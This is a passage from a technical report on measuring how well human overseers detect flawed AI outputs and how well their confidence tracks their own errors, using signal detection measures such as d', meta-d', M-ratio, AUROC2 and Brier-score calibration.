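The same counts can't show how well a reviewer judges her own verdicts. The discerning but fallible reviewer from the earlier tables rejects 60 of 100 flawed code changes and 10 of 100 sound ones, so she is right 150 times and wrong 50 times. Suppose she is highly confident in 90 of the right verdicts and 15 of the wrong ones. If the team rechecks every change she was less sure of, it looks at 95 changes and finds 35 of her 50 mistakes. If she had instead been highly confident in 30 of the wrong verdicts, the team would recheck 80 changes and find 20 mistakes. That is one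 mistake in every four changes, the same rate it would expect from choosing changes at random. Her verdicts, *d'* and *c* are the same in both cases.

A tester can collect the verdict and the confidence together on the six-point scale used for the ROC curve. Fleming and Lau describe such a scale, where 3 and 4 are the unsure answers. To get the data for the type-2 analysis, the tester treats distance from the middle of the scale as confidence, so 1 and 6 both count as high confidence.

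Testers may learn more by asking for confidence separately, after the verdict. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, predicted that people's confidence ratings would better distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones if they gave the ratings after choosing, because the act of choosing carries information about what they had perceived. They then found that Siedlecka and colleagues had already tested this with anagrams. People who decided whether a word solved the anagram and then rated their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who rated first. Each person rated in only one order, and no one has shown that the effect holds for reviewers of AI outputs, but asking in that order takes no extra work.

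### What the overseer knows that the AI doesn't

Treating the overseer's task as judging the AI's decision helps explain where the score comes from, even if treating it as detecting flaws gives the same score. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) divides any decision with a confidence rating between an "actor", who decides, and a "rater", who judges the decision, possibly with different information. The two are usually the same person in psychology experiments, but in oversight the actor is the AI and the rater is the overseer.

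Fleming and Daw give this idea a mathematical form. They built their model to explain how people evaluate themselves, and they introduce it with two separate people because the calculation is the same. The true state of the world is +1 or −1, say fracture or no fracture. The actor receives a noisy impression of it and answers according to whether the impression is above or below zero. The rater receives another noisy impression, sees the actor's answer, and works out the probability that the answer is right:

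$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{impression, answer}) \propto P(\text{state} \mid \text{impression}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{impression, state})$$

The last factor depends on how reliable the actor is and on how correlated the two impressions are once the true state is fixed, that is, how much the same things mislead both. For example, a crease that looks like a fracture line on the image could fool both the AI and the radiologist. But a physical examination of the patient would give the radiologist information whose errors are separate from those in the image.

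Suppose fractures and healthy bones are equally common and both impressions have a standard deviation of 1. The AI and the overseer would then each be right 84% of the time working alone. An ideal overseer rejects the AI's answer whenever it is more likely wrong than right. Under these assumptions, the model gives the following results.

| Correlation between impressions | AI errors caught | Correct answers rejected | *d'* |
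|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 3% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | – |

The overseer is equally good at reading X-rays in every row. With a correlation of 1 and equal noise, she has the same impression as the AI every time, so she always agrees with it and catches none of its errors. Fleming and Daw make this point about people judging their own choices. People who base their confidence on exactly the evidence they used to choose can feel unsure, but they can never conclude that they probably chose wrong.

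Conversely, an overseer with better information than the AI can judge the AI's decisions more accurately than the AI makes them. This is impossible in the simplest models of self-judgment, where a person's skill at the task limits how well their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. That limit doesn't apply when someone else made the decision, so measures that compare confidence with skill at the task make sense only if both come from the same overseer.

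Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, measured how well people judge another person's decisions. They analysed data from 48 women, tested in pairs. In each pair, one woman heard two tones, said which was higher and rated her confidence from 1 to 4, while the other watched and guessed that confidence without seeing the rating. The researchers checked how well the guesses separated the first woman's right answers from her wrong ones, which they call a nonconventional use of the type-2 measure. Their score is roughly the probability that a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

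| Who gave the ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| The woman doing the task, about herself | 0.60 |
| An observer who also heard the tones | 0.59 |
| An observer who could not hear the tones | 0.53 |
| The woman herself, watching a silent video of her own session | 0.53 |

Observers who could hear the tones judged someone else about as well as people doing the task judged themselves. Without the sound, people judged themselves no more accurately than they judged a stranger. Accuracy depended mainly on access to the evidence, though observers who couldn't hear the tones still did slightly better than chance, partly by noticing how long the other woman took to answer. Unlike overseers, the observers had to guess how confident the other woman felt, rather than whether she was right. An observer who perfectly read the feelings of a confidently mistaken person would have scored badly.

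### Overseers who don't seem to be judging the output

Some overseers hardly examine the AI's answer at all. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the overseer solves it herself, then rejects the AI's answer if it differs from hers. She is right 75% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI is wrong, she disagrees whenever she is right, so her hit rate is 75%. When the AI is right, she disagrees whenever she is wrong, so her false-alarm rate is 25%. Then

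$$d' = z(0.75) - z(0.25) = 2z(0.75) \approx 1.35$$

The formula doesn't include the AI's accuracy. The score depends only on her own skill at the questions and doesn't reflect any ability to spot faults in an argument. It still measures how well she tells flawed outputs from sound ones, so a team that cares only about the result has no reason to discount it.

But her *d'* equals her own skill only under those assumptions. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the two tend to get the same questions wrong, so she solves only half of the questions the AI misses. To keep her overall accuracy at 75%, she must solve 78% of the questions the AI gets right. Her hit rate is then 50%, her false-alarm rate is 22%, and *d'* drops to about 0.8.

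With four possible answers, the overseer's score rises instead. If she and the AI choose among the wrong answers at random and their errors are again independent, she also disagrees with the AI in two thirds of the cases where both are wrong. Her hit rate rises to 92% while her false-alarm rate stays at 25%, so *d'* becomes 2.1 even though she hasn't improved at anything. If overseers work this way, we can't compare a test with two options and a test with four on *d'* alone.

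An overseer who sees the AI's stated confidence can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance without any skill at the questions. Suppose the AI reports low confidence on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An overseer who rejects exactly the low-confidence answers gets a *d'* of 1.1 without reading them. The AI is doing the type-2 task on its own decisions, and the overseer is only passing along the result. If the AI were replaced by one that always sounded sure, she could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To find out what she adds, a tester can compare her verdicts on flawed and sound outputs that carry the same stated confidence. If she rejects the flawed ones more often, she is using something besides the AI's stated confidence.

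Another overseer may notice bad style but not bad reasoning. If 70% of the flawed outputs in a test are clumsily written and only 20% of the sound ones are, rejecting clumsy writing gives a *d'* of about 1.4. On a second test, where the flawed outputs are as polished as the sound ones, the same habit gives a *d'* of zero. Both figures are correct for their own tests. Calling the task type-2 would not remove the difference, because the counts would be the same. The tester has to decide which flaws matter, then make the flawed and sound outputs alike in everything else.

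In all these cases, flaw detection gives a usable score without a theory of how the overseer reached her verdict. It also works for a code change or a long summary, where the AI has done much more than choose between two states of the world. From here on, this report uses "sensitivity" and "response bias" for the type-1 task of telling flawed outputs from sound ones, and "confidence sensitivity" for the overseer's judgment of her own verdicts. Viewing the overseer's task as judging the AI's decision still helps explain a score, especially when she and the AI may share blind spots.

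### Why the normal curves don't carry over

Several researchers have applied the formula for *d'* to confidence, replacing the hit rate with the share of right verdicts that were given with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate with the share of wrong verdicts that were. They call the result type-2 *d'*. Fleming and Lau advise against this because the formula assumes two normal distributions of equal spread, and Galvin and colleagues showed that when the type-1 distributions fit that assumption, the type-2 distributions are neither normal nor equal in spread.

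For example, a reviewer on a balanced test might have a *d'* of 2 and a threshold halfway between her average impressions of flawed and sound changes. Her confidence is the distance between her impression and the threshold. Her impressions of flawed changes form a normal curve centred one standard deviation above the threshold. Impressions above the threshold lead to right verdicts, so the confidence of right verdicts follows a normal curve with its lower end cut off. Impressions below it lead to wrong verdicts, whose confidence follows only the tail of the curve, which is highest at zero and falls from there. Sound changes give the mirror image. The confidence of right verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.79, against 0.45 for wrong ones.

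If she calls herself highly confident whenever the distance exceeds some cut-off, her type-2 *d'* depends on where she puts it:

| Cut-off for high confidence | Right verdicts with high confidence | Wrong verdicts with high confidence | Type-2 *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 42% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 59% | 14% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 4% | 1.4 |

Moving her threshold for rejection also changes the distributions. If she became as reluctant to reject as the reviewer who catches half of the flaws and rejects 2.3% of the sound changes, about 96% of her mistakes on a balanced test would be misses, so the distribution of her confidence when wrong would come almost entirely from misses.

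The problem is milder when the overseer judges the AI's decisions. In Fleming and Daw's model, sorting cases by whether the AI was right leaves the overseer's impressions normally distributed for each answer the AI gives, as long as her impressions are independent of the AI's. If the two are correlated, sorting skews the distributions. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, the skew is slight, and replacing the ideal threshold with a rule of rejecting the AI's answer whenever she disagrees with it changes the calculated *d'* by less than 0.05.

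The error in measuring an overseer's confidence in her own verdicts is large enough to mislead. A reviewer could raise her type-2 *d'* from 1.1 to 1.4 just by saying "very confident" less often, and her employer might wrongly conclude that she had become better at recognising her own mistakes.

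## How well an overseer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

If a team sends doubtful verdicts to a second reviewer, or lets the more confident of two reviewers settle a disagreement, it is relying on overseers to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose a reviewer gives 200 verdicts, 150 of them right, and rates her confidence in each from 1 to 4.

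| Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 3 | 45 | 12 | 79% |
| 2 | 30 | 13 | 70% |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 50% |

If the team rechecks the 73 verdicts that the overseer rated 1 or 2 for confidence, it finds 28 of her 50 mistakes. Rechecking 73 verdicts at random would find about 18. Her confidence ratings are useful, but the team still misses 22 mistakes, including ten in verdicts she gave her highest rating.

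### From average ratings to AUROC2

The simplest measure is the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong verdicts. Her right verdicts have an average rating of 3.00 and her wrong ones 2.34, a difference of 0.66. This number depends on the scale and on how people use it. A cautious reviewer who never gives a rating above 2 can't get a difference larger than 1, however well she can tell which of her verdicts are wrong.

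Phi is the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with right verdicts coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0. Here it is 0.27.

The Goodman-Kruskal gamma uses only the order of the ratings. Pair each of the 150 right verdicts with each of the 50 wrong ones, which makes 7,500 pairs. The right verdict has the higher rating in 4,110 pairs and the lower rating in 1,635, and the other 1,755 are ties. Gamma leaves out the ties:

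$$\gamma = \frac{4110 - 1635}{4110 + 1635} = 0.43$$

Because gamma leaves out ties, it can greatly overstate how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If the reviewer gave a lower rating to one of her mistakes and a 4 to every other verdict, no wrong verdict would have a higher rating than a right one. Gamma would be a perfect 1, even though her confidence had flagged only one mistake out of 50. *How to measure metacognition* warns that both phi and gamma also shift with a person's general readiness to give high ratings.

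AUROC2 is the chance that a random right verdict has a higher rating than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC2} = \frac{4110 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1755}{7500} = 0.665$$

A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means every right verdict has a higher confidence rating than every wrong one. The reviewer who flagged a single mistake would score 0.51.

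The name stands for the area under the type-2 ROC curve, which works like the ROC curve for verdicts. The horizontal axis is the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence, and the vertical axis is the share of right verdicts given with high confidence. If only a 4 counts as high, the reviewer's shares are 20% of wrong verdicts and 40% of right ones. Counting 3 as high too raises them to 44% and 70%, and adding 2 raises them to 70% and 90%. The curve runs in straight lines from the bottom left corner through these three points to the top right corner, staying above the diagonal in between. The area under it is 0.665, the same as before.

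AUROC2 doesn't assume any particular shape for the distributions of confidence, and in theory a general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't affect it. But it depends heavily on skill at the task. Under the equal-variance model, an ideal observer would score 0.66 with a *d'* of 1, 0.80 with a *d'* of 2 and 0.90 with a *d'* of 3. This assumes that her threshold is halfway between flawed and sound outputs, and that she rates her confidence on a fine scale, based on exactly the impression that led to her verdict. As the task gets easier, a larger share of her mistakes come from impressions close to the threshold, so she can recognise them more easily. A reviewer who moves to simpler code could therefore get a higher AUROC2 without understanding her own judgment any better.

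### Meta-*d'*

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-*d'* that takes skill and response bias into account. It is the *d'* at which an ideal observer would produce the observed confidence ratings. Meta-*d'* is in the same units as *d'*, so a tester can compare the two directly.

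The calculation, which Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give in full, starts from *d'* and *c*, worked out from the verdicts alone. Measure impressions from the halfway point, so that flawed outputs average *d'*/2, sound outputs average −*d'*/2, and the reviewer rejects anything above *c*. Suppose she is highly confident in a rejection when her impression also exceeds a stricter cut-off, *t*. For an ideal observer, the shares of right and wrong rejections with high confidence are then

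$$\frac{\Phi(d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(d'/2 - c)} \quad \text{(right)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(-d'/2 - c)} \quad \text{(wrong)}$$

Each numerator is the probability that the overseer's impression falls above the confidence cut-off, and each denominator is the probability that the overseer rejects the output. The calculation for acceptances is the same, except that the confidence cut-off is below *c* and the probabilities are for impressions that fall below the cut-offs. A scale with four confidence ratings needs three confidence cut-offs on each side of *c*.

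For given values of *d'* and *c*, moving the cut-off *t* traces out exactly one type-2 ROC curve for rejections, and moving the other cut-off traces out one for acceptances. Since *d'* and *c* can be estimated from a reviewer's verdicts, those verdicts are enough to predict how well her confidence should separate right from wrong. Meta-*d'* is calculated in the opposite direction, by finding the *d'* that would have generated her actual confidence ratings.

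For each *d'* the search tries, it also has to set a threshold. Maniscalco and Lau do this by keeping the relative criterion, *c'* = *c*/*d'*, at the value from the reviewer's verdicts. The reluctant reviewer from earlier has a *d'* of 2 and a *c* of 1, so her *c'* is 0.5 and her threshold is at the average flawed output. If the search tries a *d'* of 1, it sets *c* to 0.5, which again puts the threshold at the average flawed output. If *c* stayed at 1, the threshold would be half a standard deviation higher, and the imaginary observer would be more reluctant than the reviewer.

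A computer then finds the meta-*d'* and cut-offs that maximise the likelihood of the ratings. For each combination of true state, verdict and rating, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that rating, multiplies it by the number of times the rating occurred, and adds up the results:

$$\log L = \sum n(\text{rating} \mid \text{truth, verdict}) \times \log P(\text{rating} \mid \text{truth, verdict})$$

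Suppose the reviewer with 200 verdicts saw equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, judged 75% of each kind correctly, and gave confidence ratings in the same pattern after rejections as after acceptances. Her *d'* is then 1.35 and her *c* is zero. The table compares her ratings with the best fit and with those of an ideal observer who has the same *d'* and gives high ratings to the same share of right verdicts.

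| Ratings counted as high | Her ratings: right / wrong | Ideal, *d'* = 1.35: right / wrong | Best fit, *d'* = 1.1: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 40% / 20% | 40% / 12% | 41% / 17% |
| 3 and 4 | 70% / 44% | 70% / 40% | 70% / 45% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 90% / 70% | 90% / 74% | 88% / 75% |

The reviewer gave her top rating to 20% of her mistakes, while the ideal observer would have given it to 12%. But she was slightly better than the ideal observer at giving her worst guesses a 1. The fitted meta-*d'* of about 1.1 is a compromise between these two results.

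Because meta-*d'* is fitted to rejections and acceptances separately, it can stay the same even when an observer's pooled confidence ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones less well. Maniscalco and Lau describe an observer with a *d'* of 2 who sets her two confidence cut-offs at equal distances from the threshold and gives high confidence to 59% of right verdicts and 14% of wrong ones. If she becomes readier to feel sure after one kind of verdict and slower to feel sure after the other, those figures can become 54% and 14%. Meta-*d'* treats this as a change in where she puts her cut-offs, which is reasonable for describing the observer. But a team that rechecks every verdict without high confidence would still find 86% of her mistakes while rechecking 46% of her right verdicts instead of 41%. AUROC2 on the pooled ratings would show the loss. If she rated her confidence on a finer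 scale, the team could avoid the extra work by setting different cut-offs for rejections and acceptances.

A tester can also fit a separate meta-*d'* for each kind of verdict. This would be valuable in review, because a doubtful acceptance may let a flaw through, while a doubtful rejection usually only wastes time. However, Maniscalco and Lau show that the two values can differ simply because one class of outputs varies more than the other, as flawed outputs probably do. Conversely, if the tester builds the ordinary ROC curve from verdicts combined with confidence, confidence that better separates right verdicts from wrong ones after one kind of verdict can look like unequal variance. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, which provides free code for the fit, Maniscalco therefore recommends assuming equal variance unless the tester has a curve that doesn't rely on confidence,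 such as one made by changing the payoffs.

### Confidence relative to skill

Dividing meta-*d'* by *d'* gives the M-ratio, and subtracting *d'* from meta-*d'* gives the M-difference. The reviewer in the example has an M-ratio of about 0.8 and an M-difference of about −0.25. An M-ratio of 1, or an M-difference of zero, would mean that her confidence is as informative as her verdicts imply it should be. *How to measure metacognition* interprets an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost by the time the person rated their confidence.

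To show how such a loss can arise, Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million decisions by an observer with a *d'* of 2. After each decision but before the confidence rating, they added noise to the observer's impression, with the same standard deviation as the original noise. The decisions were as good as before, but meta-*d'* fell to 1.07, for an M-ratio of just over a half. A reviewer who forgets what worried her and one whose idea of "fairly sure" drifts during the day could get the same M-ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't identify the cause.

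The loss may be smaller than measured. *New look at computing meta-d' for confidence judgements*, a conference abstract, reports that the standard algorithm overestimates gaps between meta-*d'* and *d'*. At a *d'* of 1.16, a true gap of 10% can be measured as 30%.

Whether to use meta-*d'* or the M-ratio depends on what a team is deciding. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a meta-*d'* of 1, but Ana's *d'* is 1 and Ben's is 2. Their ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones equally well, as measured by meta-*d'*. But Ana's M-ratio is 1 and Ben's is 0.5, so his ratings make poor use of what he evidently knows. Ana's higher M-ratio is no advantage when the team is choosing verdicts to recheck. It does matter when the team is deciding whom to train in judging their own confidence, because Ben has more to gain.

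The M-ratio becomes unstable when *d'* is close to zero. Someone with a *d'* of 0.1 and a meta-*d'* of 0.3 gets an M-ratio of 3 from a difference that could easily be chance, while their M-difference is only 0.2. Researchers who prefer the ratio often analyse its logarithm, so that halving and doubling the ratio count as equal changes.

### Late evidence and ratios above 1

If a person's confidence came only from the impression behind her verdict, the M-ratio could exceed 1 only through estimation errors or unstable thresholds. Maniscalco and Lau suggested such explanations for the higher values that researchers sometimes found. Fleming and Daw report that they routinely see ratios above 1, and suggest instead that confidence can draw on evidence that the decision did not use.

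Suppose a reviewer accepts a code change and then, while rating her confidence, realises that the loop never handles an empty list. She has already submitted her verdict, so she gives it the lowest confidence rating. Her rating can therefore reveal a mistake she noticed too late to change her verdict. If this second look is as informative as the first and independent of it, the two together could support a *d'* of 2.8, compared with 2 for the first alone. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, meta-*d'*/*d'* ratios above 1 occurred alongside this kind of error detection, in which a person thinks her own answer is probably wrong.

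A high ratio of this sort helps a team that rechecks doubtful verdicts. But if reviewers often know they have just made a mistake, a simpler remedy is to let them change the verdict on the form.

Late evidence can also distort comparisons between people working at different speeds. Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, asked 32 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and then rate their confidence. They told people to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. When told to be fast, people answered in 650 milliseconds instead of 832 and were right slightly less often (76.2% of the time instead of 78.8%), but their average M-ratio was higher (0.74 instead of 0.51). This is probably because hurried people make careless mistakes, which are easier to notice afterwards than mistakes that come from unclear evidence.

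Desender and colleagues propose the v-ratio instead. In their model, evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and triggers the decision, then keeps building up until the person rates her confidence. The v-ratio is the rate at which useful evidence arrives after the decision divided by the rate before it. It did not differ significantly between the two instructions. Calculating it requires response times, and the model was designed for decisions that take about a second, so it may not suit a reviewer who spends ten minutes reading code. The warning about the M-ratio still applies to review, though, because if an employer made reviewers work faster, their M-ratio could rise while they caught fewer flaws.

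### Estimating the M-ratio for a group

The reviewer's meta-*d'* of 1.1 is very uncertain because it comes from only 200 verdicts. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6, which includes her *d'* of 1.35, so it's quite possible that her confidence is ideal.

Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, provides a method that makes better use of limited data by fitting a whole group together. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which means that it treats each person's M-ratio as a draw from a distribution for the group:

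$$\log(\text{M-ratio}_i) \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The program estimates the group's average, the spread between people and each person's own value at the same time. Someone with few or erratic ratings has less influence on the average, and the rest of the group's data help to estimate her value. The program gives a range of plausible values for the group rather than a single number. It also works when some combinations never occurred, such as a highly confident false alarm, whereas the standard method then requires adding a small amount to every count, much like the log-linear correction for *d'*.

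To estimate the M-ratio, a tester needs only to count how often an overseer gave each combination of verdict and confidence. A three-point confidence scale gives six counts for sound outputs, from "accept, very sure" to "reject, very sure", and six for flawed ones. In Fleming's simulations of groups of 20 people, the standard methods too often found that the M-ratio differed from its true value when each person had fewer than about 200 trials. The hierarchical model kept such errors under control with as few as about 50 trials per person.

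Fleming applied the model to seven patients with damage to the front of the brain and 19 healthy people, who had judged which of two patches contained more dots. The patients' group M-ratio was lower, and its estimate was less certain because there were fewer patients. A company could compare two teams of reviewers in the same way, but it should make the comparison within the model. Fleming warns against running an ordinary *t*-test on the individual estimates, because each person's estimate already depends on everyone else's.

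### Measures with other assumptions

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares 17 measures of how well confidence tracks correctness. Eight of them are new and apply the logic of the M-ratio and M-difference to the simpler scores. One divides the observed AUROC2 by the AUROC2 that signal detection theory predicts from the person's *d'* and *c*. For the reviewer in the example, that is 0.665 divided by roughly 0.70, or 0.95. This looks much better than her M-ratio of 0.8, mainly because AUROC2 is 0.5, rather than zero, when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

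Two of the 17 measures come from models of how confidence goes wrong. Meta-noise comes from a model in which the threshold for the verdict is stable but the cut-offs for confidence vary randomly between verdicts, following a lognormal distribution. A reviewer has high meta-noise if the same impression makes her "very sure" in the morning and "fairly sure" after lunch. Meta-uncertainty comes from CASANDRE, a model in which people are unsure how reliable their own impressions are. A reviewer might have a definite impression that some database code is wrong without knowing how reliable her impressions of database code are. On both measures, a higher number means worse confidence ratings.

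These models could help a team choose a remedy. Clearer definitions of the ratings might help with meta-noise, while feedback on past verdicts might help with meta-uncertainty. But the choice depends on which model accurately describes people who review AI outputs, and nobody has established that. Rahnev found no measure that clearly outperforms the M-ratio.

Dayan takes the opposite approach and makes almost no assumptions about how confidence arises. His measure, meta-*I*, is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is how much a person's rating reduces the uncertainty about whether she is right:

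$$\text{meta-}I = H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence})$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when a verdict is equally likely to be right or wrong, and zero when it is certain which one it is. The reviewer is right 75% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Once the team knows her rating, the average entropy falls to 0.76 bits, so meta-*I* is about 0.05 bits, or 6% of the original uncertainty. In an example Dayan works through, a participant in a visual experiment was right on 415 of 420 decisions made with high confidence and 440 of 578 made with low confidence. The participant's ratings removed 0.094 of the original 0.593 bits, or 16%.

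Finer confidence ratings raise meta-*I* when the extra distinctions are informative. If the reviewer had merged 3 and 4 into "high" and 1 and 2 into "low", her meta-*I* would have dropped from 0.053 to 0.038. A finer scale doesn't normally raise meta-*d'*. But meta-*I* doesn't depend on the direction of the ratings. If she had misread the form and used 1 for "very sure", her meta-*I* would have stayed the same, while her AUROC2 would have dropped from 0.665 to 0.335. The unchanged meta-*I* is fine if the team knows how to interpret her ratings, but if it sent every verdict rated 1 for a second check, it would recheck the ones she was most sure of.

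Like AUROC2, meta-*I* depends on skill at the task, and Dayan offers two ways to adjust for skill. One divides meta-*I* by the meta-*I* of an ideal observer with the same *d'*, much as the M-ratio divides meta-*d'* by *d'*. The other divides meta-*I* by the entropy of correctness, which gives the 6% and 16% above.

### True and false headlines

People who differ in how well they tell true from false can still be equally good, relative to that skill, at judging their own answers. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, asked 500 Americans whether they believed each of 70 true and 70 false news headlines, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 4. As in reviewing AI outputs, participants had to accept or reject claims made by someone else. They rejected 81% of the false headlines (hits) and 21% of the true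 ones (false alarms), and their average *d'* was 1.82. Dobbs and colleagues instead count believing a true headline as a hit.

Democrats had a clearly higher *d'* than Republicans. It was also higher for people with more education, for men and, by a small margin, for the oldest group compared with the youngest. The average M-ratio was 0.86, and it did not differ significantly by party, age, gender or education. For each of these traits, a Bayesian analysis found the data roughly 6 to 18 times more likely if M-ratio did not differ than if it did.

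The full set contained more false headlines that favoured Republicans, which could have disadvantaged Republican participants. Dobbs and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 64 headlines balanced between the parties. Democrats still had the higher *d'*, but Republicans had a slightly higher M-ratio. This advantage is uncertain because a hierarchical analysis by type of headline found no significant difference.

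Dobbs and colleagues also tested the popular idea that the least able people are the least aware of it. They found no relationship between *d'* and the M-ratio when they calculated *d'* from half of the headlines and the M-ratio from the other half. When they calculated both from the same headlines, the quarter of participants with the lowest *d'* had the highest M-ratio, the reverse of the popular idea. But *d'* is the denominator of the M-ratio, so anyone whose *d'* came out too low by chance would tend to get an inflated ratio.

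The conclusion that people who mistake misinformation for truth are aware that they might be wrong is too strong if it means that everyone's confidence is equally useful. Suppose one reviewer has a *d'* of 2.0 and another 1.5, and both have an M-ratio of 0.86. Their meta-*d'* values are 1.72 and 1.29, which correspond to an AUROC2 of about 0.76 and 0.70 if neither has a response bias and both use a fine scale. The less able reviewer uses what she knows equally well, but because she knows less, she makes more mistakes and her confidence is a poorer guide to which verdicts are wrong.

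## Calibration and how it differs from discrimination

A team that uses an overseer's confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck needs only the order of the ratings. It doesn't need to know whether "90% sure" means right nine times out of ten. AUROC2 depends only on that order, so it would be the same for a reviewer who gives ratings of 60%, 70% and 80% as for one who gives the same verdicts 97%, 98% and 99%. Forecasters call this ability to separate cases discrimination. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Under the definition in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), a forecaster is calibrated if, across all the cases she gives a probability of 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time.

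An overseer can state the probability that the AI's output is sound or the probability that her own verdict on it is right. Calibration is calculated the same way for both. Discrimination means sensitivity to flaws in the first case and confidence sensitivity in the second.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Suppose the reviewer with 200 verdicts had given percentages instead of ratings from 1 to 4.

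| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 86% | 9 |
| 85% | 57 | 79% | 6 |
| 75% | 43 | 70% | 5 |
| 60% | 30 | 50% | 10 |

Her average confidence is 83% and she is right 75% of the time, so her overconfidence is about 8 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the size of the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\,\text{confidence}_k - \text{share right}_k\,\right|$$

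The ECE is also 0.08 here, because all four gaps are in the same direction. A reviewer whose confidence was 10 points too high on half of her verdicts and 10 points too low on the rest would have no overconfidence on average but an ECE of 0.10.

ECE is noisy in small samples, and chance pushes it upwards. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who used these four numbers equally often would still get an ECE of about 0.04 on 200 verdicts. If people may give any number from 0 to 100, the tester also has to group the answers, and the choice of groups can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the plots looked drastically different. They propose using the data to choose the groups, by merging neighbouring groups whenever the higher forecast went with a lower observed frequency.

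Readers also have to check what an author means by "calibration". *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it to mean whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly, which is discrimination.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. If the overseer stated the probability *f_k* on *n_k* occasions and was right on a share *o_k* of them, and *o* is her overall share right, then

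$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (o_k - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration term and, despite its name, a higher value means worse calibration. Resolution is the discrimination term, and it grows as the groups differ more in how often she was right. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share she got right, and equals the score of someone who stated that share as their confidence every time.

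For the reviewer, the three terms are 0.0062, 0.0144 and 0.1875, which give a Brier score of 0.179. This is slightly better than she would have scored by stating 75% confidence in every verdict. Correcting her overconfidence completely would lower the score only to 0.173, so most of her remaining distance from a perfect score of zero is due to a lack of discrimination.

The stated probability *f_k* appears only in the reliability term, so resolution would not change if she replaced each of her four probabilities with a different one and kept the groups separate.

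### Two opposite overseers

One overseer checks an AI that is correct 90% of the time and rates every output 90% likely to be correct. Another checks an AI that is correct 60% of the time. She rates every correct output 100% likely to be correct and every incorrect one 75%, so she ranks all the correct outputs above the incorrect ones, but her average rating of 90% is 30 points higher than the AI's accuracy.

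| Overseer | ECE | Area under ROC curve | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ranks perfectly, 30 points too high | 0.30 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| The same, after rescaling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first overseer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good outputs from bad. Her Brier score is better than the second overseer's only because the AI she checks is more accurate. A company that rewarded reviewers for a low ECE would encourage them to find out the AI's average accuracy and state it as their confidence in every output. The Brier score doesn't have this fault. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, forecasters worsen their expected score if they state anything other than their best estimate.

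Calibration implies some discrimination when the overseer's probabilities vary. If a calibrated overseer gives some outputs a 95% chance of being sound and others a 70% chance, the first group is sound more often. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that only a constant forecast can be calibrated without any discrimination.

A formula can repair the second overseer's numbers. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, divides the Brier score into a penalty for the wrong average, a penalty for the wrong spread and a penalty for imperfect correlation with the outcomes. Hers are 0.09, 0.135 and zero. Her average is 0.3 too high and her ratings are a quarter as spread out as the outcomes, so the repair is to shift and stretch them:

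$$\text{new rating} = 0.6 + 4 \times (\text{old rating} - 0.9)$$

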